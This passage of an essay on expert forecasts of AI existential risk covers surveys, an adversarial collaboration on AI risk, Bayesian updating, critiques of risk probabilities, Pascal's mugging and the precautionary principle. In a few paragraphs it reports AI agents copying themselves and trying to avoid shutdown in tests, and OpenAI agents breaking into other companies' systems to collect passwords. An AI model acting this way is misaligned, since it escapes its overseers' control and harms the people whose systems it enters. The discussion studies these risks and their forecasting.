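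These dates apply only if the milestone comes this century, which the experts considered 80% likely. Their overall forecast is therefore roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 20% chance by 2039.

Panellists have been raising their expectations. In the summer of 2025, superforecasters most often expected AI to be comparable by 2040 to a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Nine months later, they most often compared it to a technology of the century, such as electricity, as did the experts.

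Progress has still been faster than some of the forecasts. LEAP asked for the longest task that AI would complete with 80% reliability on METR's measure by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, and METR reported 3.1 hours for a new model before the survey closed. November's best models complete week-long tasks about half the time. If their reliability falls with task length as that model's did, they would complete tasks of about seven hours with 80% reliability. The median expert did not expect eight hours until 2030, and the median superforecaster did not expect it until 2028.

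Progress in mathematics also surprised LEAP's experts. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 of them gave a 20% chance by 2030, and 60% by 2040, that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of questions in mathematics, as Bazir reports in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. AI helped to prove one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. This alone doesn't show that the experts forecast badly, since a fifth of events given a 20% chance should happen, but forecasters keep underestimating AI's progress.

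People who work on AI safety expect strong AI sooner and consider it more dangerous. In February 2026, organisers of a private summit on existential risk surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate was that AI would have an even chance of being able to automate more than 90% of jobs by 2033. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

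These people are well informed, and many have thought hard about whether AI is dangerous. They may be right that it is, but few people who had concluded otherwise would have joined them. One critic complained that the organisers had also chosen guests partly because they shared a particular outlook. Surveys of AI researchers in general may have the opposite bias, since someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has a reason not to build it.

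| Exercise | Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.38% |
| FRI tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 3% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Published AI researchers | Extinction or a permanent, severe loss of power | 5% or 10% |
| Summit survey, 2026 | People working on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

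The estimates vary partly because they cover different outcomes. One person at the summit, for example, put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. But the experts and superforecasters in the tournament answered the same question, so different definitions can't explain the gap between them.

### Eight weeks of argument

FRI next tried to find out why they disagreed. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what would settle their dispute. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy. They chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups is wider than it would be between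 typical experts and superforecasters.

The participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

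Even that small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI more seriously after GPT-4, which was released just before the project.

At the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, which suggests that they hadn't simply misunderstood each other. Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations often keep their views. When researchers asked them whether anyone had changed their mind, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated, according to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*.

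The sceptical and concerned groups agreed on much about AI's long-term effects. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and concerned participants gave 88%. The sceptics' median chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. The groups differed mainly in how soon they expected trouble. The median concerned participant thought that AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

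Many sceptics thought that killing everyone is hard and that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. They also assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, and pointed out that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. They were also much more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps, whereas sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems first.

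Low estimates did not always mean indifference. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one sceptic wrote.

### Has the sceptics' test been met?

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute, and here the answer usually had to be available by 2030. The best one for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can do three things:

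- devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help
- acquire resources effectively
- avoid deactivation when operating "in the wild", outside a controlled environment

The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

By December 2026, AI agents had copied themselves and tried to avoid shutdown in tests. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks that cloud computing companies require. By May, models had copied themselves to other computers in controlled tests against simple targets, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). In June, *Signals in the Noise* (2026) still concluded that current agents could not replicate fully autonomously with publicly available techniques.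 *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes tests by three organisations in which agents tried to avoid shutdown, but cautions that this doesn't mean they want to survive.

In July, OpenAI's agents went further outside the laboratory, breaking into other companies' systems and collecting passwords and access. That is a form of acquiring resources, but it doesn't show they could copy themselves and evade deactivation in the wild. None of the 2026 assessments reaches the conclusion the crux requires, so the crux does not appear to have been met. But with four years left for it to be met, the sceptics' 1% estimate looks too low.

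Another question that mattered to sceptics was whether, by 2030, a developer would try to disable an AI that cost at least $10 million after it showed power-seeking behaviour. They gave this a 5% chance. OpenAI took a misbehaving internal model offline in the summer of 2026, which might count, depending on how broadly one defines power-seeking. But a yes to this question would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe only to 0.2%.

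The leading crux has a larger effect on sceptics. If METR reported all three abilities, their median would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group's median would stay at 25%, because some would take the finding as a sign that dangerous AI was near, while others would be relieved that evaluators had caught it in time. The groups would still be 24 percentage points apart. For a typical pair of opponents, who differ by nearly 23 points, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about one point in expectation.

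The most informative question for sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for concerned participants it was whether well-known safety researchers would become less worried. Each group was looking to people like themselves. This need not be tribal loyalty, since it makes sense to ask what has changed when people whose reasoning you trust change their minds. But the median sceptic would not have changed their own estimate at all if the safety researchers had halved theirs.

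### Why the same evidence leaves people apart

Bayes' rule, which describes how new evidence should change a probability, shows that people can respond sensibly to the same evidence and still disagree. Suppose an alarming discovery has a 50% chance of turning up if AI will cause a catastrophe, and a 10% chance if it won't. The discovery is then five times as likely if the danger is real.

Someone who starts with a risk estimate of 20% can imagine 1,000 possible worlds, 200 of them heading for catastrophe. The discovery occurs in 100 of those 200 worlds and in 80 of the 800 safe ones. Since 100 of the 180 worlds with the discovery are heading for catastrophe, the estimate should rise to about 56%.

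Someone who starts at 0.12% can imagine 100,000 worlds, 120 of them dangerous. The discovery occurs in 60 of the dangerous worlds and 9,988 of the 99,880 safe ones. Only 60 of the 10,048 worlds with the discovery, or about 0.6%, are dangerous, so most of the alarms this person can expect are false.

Bayes' rule is simpler when probabilities are written as odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

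new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the danger is real ÷ chance of the evidence if it isn't)

Here both people multiply their odds by five. The table shows the effect of more independent discoveries of the same strength.

| Alarming discoveries | Concerned | Sceptical | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.6% | 55 |
| 2 | 86% | 2.9% | 83 |
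| 3 | 97% | 13% | 84 |
| 4 | 99.4% | 43% | 56 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 79% | 21 |

The gap returns to about its starting size only after five discoveries, and by then both people think catastrophe is likely. Reassuring evidence narrows the gap faster. One discovery that is five times likelier if AI is safe than if it is dangerous would lower 20% to 4.8% and 0.12% to 0.024%, leaving less than five points between them. This fits Rosenberg and colleagues' finding that the leading crux was expected to bring the groups together mainly because years without dangerous abilities would reassure the concerned group.

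The starting numbers therefore matter a great deal. The economist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't keep disagreeing if they start from the same probabilities, know each other's current estimates, and know that they all know them. But as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes, the assumption of shared starting probabilities is doubtful. Superforecasters often start from how rarely something has happened before, which gives a very low probability of human extinction, while concerned participants start from what happened to less intelligent species, which gives a high one. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which starting point is better.

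The example also assumes that both people agree on how strong the evidence is. A report of all three abilities in the leading crux would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, which means treating the report as about ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The median concerned participant's estimate would not change, which means treating the report as equally likely either way.

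### Design or emergence?

In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) offer an explanation for such differences. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, which features long interviews with scientists and company heads. They then compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, including pairs from people who had never met, and looked for the premises at the root of each disagreement.

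About 40% of these basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, 19% were about present facts, and only 11% were about values. Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled. Both considered extinction unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from its failures.

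Koçak and colleagues trace the dispute to whether people see AI as designed or emergent. Optimists tend to see AI as something people design, so its makers can anticipate and control what it does. They also argue that it lacks the drives evolution gave animals and will develop gradually. Pessimists tend to see AI as a process whose abilities and failures emerge unplanned, and which may outpace its makers' ability to control it.

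The guests on one podcast are not a fair sample of experts, and what people say in an interview may not be what convinced them. Software did most of the classification, although two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented. The result is more credible because the adversarial collaboration, which used a different method, also found that the groups differed mainly in what they expected to happen.

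The contrast between design and emergence may explain why people draw different lessons from the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. LeCun concluded that the company had built leaky sandboxes, which better engineers could have prevented. People who think dangerous behaviour emerges in training care more that nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone. Both descriptions are accurate, so a fuller account of the incident would probably not settle the argument. It would be better to test whether developers can predict the next failure.

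## Can probabilities this uncertain guide a decision?

After eight weeks of argument, one group of well-informed people put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and another put it at 20%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) concluded that governments should not base decisions on such numbers. They point out that people have no reason to accept a probability just because someone states it. If the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land on Earth within ten years, nobody would prepare for it without first asking why they thought so.

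They see only three ways for a forecaster to persuade a doubter: counting past cases, calculating from a theory, or asking the doubter to trust the forecaster's judgement. In their view, all three fail for extinction from AI.

### Where the numbers come from

Insurers estimate a driver's risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar, but that is accurate enough to set a premium. People who forecast extinction from AI have tried comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. They accept that no event has a single correct reference class, so AI differs from car accidents only in degree, but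 they consider the difference very large.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past examples. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that wrecked civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how rare the large ones are. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. No comparable theory exists for AI, because the unknowns concern technological progress and government. Forecasts that start from the computing power of the brain rest on assumptions with much less support, and they don't address loss of control.

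Even plentiful data may not be enough to estimate the chance of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a record of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the frequency of attacks falls very regularly as the death toll rises. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a three in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But this assumes the pattern holds for attacks millions of times as deadly as any on record, and a very slight downward curve in the trend line would make the answer at least a thousand times smaller.

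Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can offer only a judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They looked at the reasons that participants gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament and found the kind of speculation that anyone might produce. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

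The wording of a question can also change the answer greatly. As titotal recounts, the institute asked members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. It then gave people examples of rare events, such as the one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to one in 30 million. Whatever the true probability is, at least one of those answers is off by a factor of more than 700.

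### Can a track record show whom to trust?

People trust a weather forecaster whose methods they don't understand, because they can check the results. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that checking results wouldn't work for very unlikely events. Two forecasters, F and G, predict different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it, and G does too, except that G says 1% for anything less likely than that, even an event with a one in a million chance.

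The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. G's floor lowers G's score by roughly 0.01, but only on one event in a hundred, so F's average advantage is roughly 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The average of N scores varies by chance by about √(0.1/N), and it takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts to bring this well below 0.0001. The Brier score uses the squared gap between the forecast and the result, which makes F's advantage about a hundred times smaller, so telling the two forecasters apart would take about a trillion forecasts.

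These figures are so large partly because F and G predict different events, nearly all of them ordinary ones. If they predicted the same events, their scores would differ only where G's floor applied, so most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If those events all had a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. A cruder error would show up sooner. If 300 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens (0.99³⁰⁰). So if a forecaster gave each of them a 1% chance and none happened, that would suggest the forecaster had exaggerated the probabilities.

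People can therefore test whether someone exaggerates small risks, provided there are many such risks to check. The more serious problem is that someone who judges rare floods and bankruptcies accurately may still be wrong about AI. A superb election forecaster who predicted an alien landing wouldn't persuade anyone, because skill at forecasting elections probably doesn't carry over to predicting alien landings.

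Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates upwards. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero and then sees it happen gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to estimate high. But they note that the best strategy under such rules is to report the average of the range. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 10% equally plausible should say about 5%, which is close to the top of the range but not an exaggeration.

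### Reasons the public can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They give the example of restrictions on open AI models, which would require a sacrifice from the people and companies that benefit from those models. Citing a probability from a panel of forecasters wouldn't explain why that sacrifice is justified.

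This is a good objection to a costly policy that rests only on a number, but it is weaker against one that rests on an argument, which citizens can examine. Carlsmith's estimate, for example, has six steps, and a critic can dispute any of them. People whom a risk might harm can also ask for reasons. The Los Alamos physicists never asked the public whether a small chance of igniting the air was acceptable, though they owed the public an explanation. A company that takes chances with a powerful AI system also owes an explanation to everyone it might harm.

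### What unreliable numbers can still do

Forecasters who defend explicit numbers point out that without them, people use vague words that hide disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, write about what would be helpful if the risk were "negligible", which one reader may take to mean 1% and another one in a billion. Numbers don't remove all confusion about such words. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. That is about a thousand times what these forecasters would call optimistic, but they could see the difference only because she had given a number.

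Numbers also help people catch their own contradictions. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. They also see a 1% chance of a huge cyberattack by AI, and say that such an attack would raise their estimate to one in a thousand. The chance of both an attack and a catastrophe is then 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times their estimate for a catastrophe of any kind. If they had said "very unlikely" throughout, they would probably never have noticed the contradiction.

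A changing estimate can be informative too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. This example gives only limited support to forecasts of extinction, because the forecasters could watch an army gather and knew they would have an answer within about a year.

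One reader of the essay objected that uncertainty weakens low estimates of risk as well as high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. That is also a claim about how likely a catastrophe is, and if the evidence is too weak to support a high estimate, it's hard to see how it supports this one. They partly address this by placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom, which is why they don't discuss possible underestimates. A burden of proof can determine who has to make a case, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small.

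Ignorance doesn't justify a high estimate either. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't erupt, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so Ed's answer is about 700 times too high.

A government can decline to name a probability, but it still has to decide what to do, and its decision implies something about the probability. By an expected value calculation, a safety measure is worth its cost if

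probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × size of the loss > cost

Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk. Count only the eight billion people alive today, and value each life at $1 million. The programme is then worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above one in 80,000. A government that turns it down is acting as if the chance is lower than that, the programme wouldn't work, or something else matters more. If the programme cost $10 trillion instead, the threshold would be 1.25%. Estimates of 0.12% and 20% are both far above the first threshold, so even unreliable estimates like these can guide the decision about the cheaper programme. They don't settle the decision about the more expensive one, because only 20% is above 1.25%.

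The share of the risk that a measure would remove is at least as hard to estimate as the risk itself. As another of the essay's readers observed, policymakers need to know what a measure would change, and it is unclear what forecasters assume about efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe. If astronomers counted such efforts, and were certain that we would deflect any large asteroid, they would put the chance of a disastrous impact near zero, but we would still need to deflect asteroids. Astronomers avoid this problem by calculating the risk without any human action. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as they make them useful. A government therefore can't learn from a 5% forecast what any particular law would change, and polling the same forecasters more carefully about the same question won't fill this serious gap.

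Narayanan and Kapoor concede more than their title suggests. They do not object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, or to forecasting extinction as academic work or as an aid to private decisions. They argue that present forecasts lack support, but allow that this could change. They want governments to act on the risk, though not to restrict AI development. They also think that people can usefully forecast milestones such as test scores and effects on jobs, because forecasters can build a track record on those.

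In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if they agreed with this forecast, they would support making a safe transition to AGI a global priority. They didn't agree, because the question defined intelligence by performance in university exams, which they considered a poor guide to real work. Exams are a poor guide, but AI systems have since completed software tasks that take people a week and proved theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades. The concession therefore matters more in 2026, because it is harder to dismiss such forecasts on the grounds that they concern exams.

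### A range instead of a number

If the evidence doesn't support a single number, a person can use a range, called an imprecise probability. For example, the two groups that Rosenberg and colleagues brought together provide a range of 0.12% to 20%. Someone who adopts this range is saying that they can't determine from the evidence how much weight to give each number in it. Treating every number as equally likely would instead amount to a single probability of about 10%.

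A range of probabilities makes decisions harder, because the best option may differ across the range. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and a safeguard costs 20 units and halves the risk.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss without the safeguard | Expected loss with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 1.2 | 20.6 |
| 4% | 40 | 40 |
| 20% | 200 | 120 |

A cautious rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst expected loss. The worst expected losses are 200 without the safeguard and 120 with it, so a cautious government buys the safeguard. A permissive rule allows any option that is best for at least one probability in the range. Going without the safeguard is best below 4% and buying it above 4%, so a permissive government may do either.

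Both rules have faults. A cautious government pays attention only to the top of this range. It would still buy the safeguard if sceptics found evidence strong enough to lower the bottom from 0.12% to zero, but it would pay more than four times as much if one very pessimistic expert raised the top to 90%.

The permissive rule gives little guidance, and following it can waste money whatever the true probability is. Suppose the safeguard costs 10 units to build and another 10 to run. A government that follows the rule may build it and then decide not to run it, since each choice is best for some probability in the range. It would then have spent 10 units for no benefit.

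The rules agree when the loss from using a safeguard is small enough. If that loss is half a unit, the safeguard reduces the total expected loss even at 0.12%, from 1.2 units to 1.1, so both rules require it. The rules may also agree when even the lowest probability in the range is alarming. One of the sceptics in the study wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise think that even a 1% risk would have drastic implications, which is why they object so strongly to accepting the figure without good evidence. Arguing about whether the risk is 5% or 20% may therefore matter less than finding out whether it is far below 1%. A range doesn't help with that, because the method gives no reason for this one to stop at 0.12% rather than 0.001%.

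### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Assigning even a range of probabilities requires knowing what could happen. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson study how to make decisions without knowing all the possibilities. They call this condition "limited awareness" and the discovery of a missing possibility "awareness growth". When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought importing coal was a reasonable alternative. Hydropower was arguably the right choice, but the people who made it were unaware of one of the best reasons for it, which was coal's effect on the climate.

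People can't list what they haven't thought of, but they can leave room for it. Steele and Stefánsson add an extra outcome to the list, which simply stands for something else, and give it a probability and a value like any other. Their main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which nobody has tried on the necessary scale. Suppose that the outcomes people can foresee have a combined probability of 90% and are worth 10 units on average compared with doing nothing. Suppose also that the unforeseen ones have a probability of 10% and are worth −200. The expected value of the plan is then

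0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11

A policymaker could consistently favour the plan in every situation they can describe and still reject it overall.

The answer depends mostly on the −200. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that people can base such a figure on experience, such as how often new technologies have disrupted nature and society in unexpected ways. But most people in the late 1960s didn't foresee that linking a few house-sized computers would lead to pocket-sized computers with access to most human knowledge. Someone with that example in mind might value the unforeseen outcomes at +50, which would make the plan worth 14 units.

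They also set out an argument that people should not expect awareness growth to move their probabilities in a particular direction. If you are sure you will worry more about AI after thinking of more ways it could go wrong, you should worry more already. It is much harder to say in advance how a new possibility should change your other beliefs. One proposed rule, which keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities fixed, fails in some cases. Suppose you are wondering whether your partner and your friend are having an affair or are just close, and it occurs to you that they might be meeting to plan your surprise party. An affair should now seem less likely compared with friendship. Chloé de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that ordinary probability theory can still account for such changes, because a person whose awareness grows is learning to draw finer distinctions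 among possibilities.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks scientists are nearly always missing something important. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he bases this on past theories, such as Aristotle's, Descartes's and Newton's theories of motion. While each theory was dominant, the available evidence also supported the later theories that replaced it, but nobody had yet thought of them. Stanford infers that our own best theories probably have equally good rivals too. Philip Kitcher had already given a common reply to worries about merely possible rivals, which is to ask for an actual one and then consider it.

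Kitcher's reply works well for physicists, who can change their minds when a better theory appears, but less well for a government if that theory might come too late. Unforeseen possibilities can also be good, as the early fluency of language models was for safety, so they justify widening the range of estimates in both directions. They also support Collingridge's advice to prefer reversible decisions, which people can still change when they discover something new.

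### Is concern about strong AI a Pascal's mugging?

Some people respond to this uncertainty by arguing that if extinction is bad enough, even a tiny chance of it should outweigh everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a minute chance of eternal happiness has infinite value.

A similar problem arises without infinite values. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun and instead offers Pascal extra days of happy life, provided by magic, in return for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion days. The expected return is 100 days, and the money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. Because he always maximises expected value, he hands over the wallet.

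In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour replaces the mugger's magic with existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that buying one more pint will keep a brewery's vaccine laboratory open and save humanity from a plague. The descendant puts the chance that this is true at one in a quadrillion. But ten quadrillion people could live on Earth over the next billion years, so the £2 pint saves ten lives in expectation. He then struggles even to choose between two routes to the shops, because one might make him slightly more likely to crash into a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war.

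Nearly everyone agrees that Pascal should keep his wallet, but philosophers disagree about why. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the mistake in handing it over was to take wild estimates literally. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) compares a new restaurant whose three reviews average 5 stars with an older one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. The older one is the better bet. To correct for small numbers of reviews, a beer-rating website adds ten imaginary reviews of 3.66, the average for all beers, to each beer's real ones. By that method the new restaurant would score (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13, or about 4.0, and the older one about 4.7.

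Karnofsky treated estimates of how much good an action does in the same way. Experience gives us some idea of what our actions usually achieve, which he represented by a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone then estimates that a particular action is worth X, with a standard error of s. The best combined estimate is an average that gives each source a weight of 1 divided by its variance:

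(0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) ÷ (1 + 1/s²) = X ÷ (s² + 1)

For a claim like the mugger's, Karnofsky assumed that the error is as large as the estimate, so s equals X. A claimed value of 1,000 then shrinks to 1,000 ÷ 1,000,001, or about 0.001.

| Claimed value, with a standard error of the same size | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |

Pascal should expect less as the mugger promises more. A rough discount isn't enough to capture this. Someone who gives the claim in the last row a 99.99% chance of being false, and multiplies the remaining 0.01% by its full value, would still value it at 100. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, wrote up the mathematics for Karnofsky.

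Toby Ord replied in a comment that rough estimates need adjusting, but a bell curve is wrong for cases like the mugging. On Karnofsky's bell curve, only about one action in a billion is worth more than six units. But inventing a vaccine may do millions of times as much good as an ordinary kind act, so a realistic curve has to give extreme values more probability. Large estimates then shrink less. Better evidence also reduces the shrinkage. If several independent studies cut the standard error of a 1,000-unit estimate from 1,000 to 10, the combined estimate would be about 10 instead of 0.001.

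Most published estimates of the risk from AI are too high for the Pascal's mugging objection to apply. Even the sceptics' estimate, a 0.12% chance of catastrophe by 2100, is slightly higher than the 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of fire that makes it sensible to insure a house. If the catastrophe were extinction, a 0.12% chance would mean an expected loss of almost 10 million of the people alive today, without counting future generations. Anyone who accepts that estimate can justify concern without appealing to astronomical stakes.

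The objection is stronger if the probability is one in 10 million, Ng's figure for a century, or one in 30 million, the public's figure. The expected losses are then about 800 and 270 living people, respectively, which could justify some research but hardly a halt to AI development. Arguing for a halt at those probabilities would require an appeal to the quadrillions of people who might live later, as Balfour's mugger makes.

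GiveWell reported meeting many people who do argue this way. They thought that charities working against extinction must be the best, because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) answered a similar charge by saying that people concerned about AI generally distrust the argument and don't depend on it. Both can be correct, since a movement's main case may be sounder than some of its supporters' arguments.

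A tiny probability can also come from dividing a large effort among many people. If a million people together remove a 1% risk, each reduces the risk by one in 100 million on average, and it would be odd to call their joint effort a Pascal's mugging.

Karnofsky's formula applies to the value of an action, such as supporting a charity or a law that would supposedly reduce the chance of catastrophe. It therefore doesn't make a 10% chance of catastrophe negligible. People can be right about the danger and still propose a remedy that doesn't work, and Karnofsky's rule of thumb was that the more someone asked him to do, the more evidence he required.

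## What does the precautionary principle require for a technology that does not yet exist?

Karnofsky was wary of acting on too little evidence, but supporters of the precautionary principle worry that waiting for more could leave it too late to act. Asbestos is one of their standard examples. Regulators disregarded early warnings because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time the proof came, many people had breathed it in.

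The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require protective action before scientists have established a harm. Strong AI is a difficult case for all of them because it does not exist yet, so researchers cannot examine it as they could examine asbestos.

### The parts of a precautionary rule

Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that the philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the principle. Each version specifies a harm that an activity might cause, how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and a response, from paying for research to a complete ban.

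The two best-known versions of the precautionary principle differ in every part. Governments adopted the *Rio Declaration* at a United Nations conference in 1992. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* at a meeting in Wisconsin in 1998.

| | Rio, 1992 | Wingspread, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any harm to human health or the environment |
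| Evidence | A threat, without full scientific certainty | A threat, even if scientists have not fully established some causes and effects |
| Response | Don't use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautionary measures |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On the people who want to go ahead |

In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls versions of the principle like Rio's weak and thinks no reasonable person could object to them. They may be too easy to obey. Turner and Hartzell point out that a company can comply with the Rio text without taking any precautions, as long as it doesn't give scientific uncertainty as its reason.

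The philosopher Daniel Steel thinks the weak version still has some force. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, he treats it as a limit on how governments may reach decisions. They can't rely on a method that leads to inaction whenever a number is missing, as cost-benefit analysis does when nobody can supply the probabilities. A government could accept Narayanan and Kapoor's view that forecasts of extinction from AI are unreliable, but under the Rio rule it could not treat that as a sufficient reason to do nothing. It would still have to find a measure that is worth its cost.

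The Wingspread version requires more but leaves a lot unclear, including who should pay and how much precaution is enough. Turner and Hartzell distinguish between giving up an activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage and repairing it afterwards. Repair would be impossible if the harm were human extinction. Turner and Hartzell also point out that people need to understand how an activity would cause harm to choose the most effective precaution, but the principle is meant for cases where they don't. This problem is especially serious for a machine that hasn't been built. In 2017, nobody could have said with any confidence whether a limit on computing power would make strong AI safer than a rule about training methods would.

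The burden of proof raises a similar problem. Critics have taken it to mean that developers must prove safety with certainty, which nobody can do. Defenders reply that developers would only have to meet a set standard, and that having to meet it gives them a reason to look for dangers. If a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker may prefer not to learn about its dangers.

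Nobody can test a machine that has no design, so in 2017 a requirement to prove safety could only have stopped research or been put off until there was something to test. Companies now have systems to test, but someone still has to choose the standard. Passing all 297 of the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios, for example, might be enough to meet a standard of one failure in a hundred, but not one in a thousand.

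### Sunstein's charge that precaution forbids itself

Sunstein mainly criticizes the strong version of the precautionary principle, which he defines as a rule that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He accepts that the risk must have some minimal scientific plausibility. He objects that the rule forbids every option, including inaction and precaution itself.

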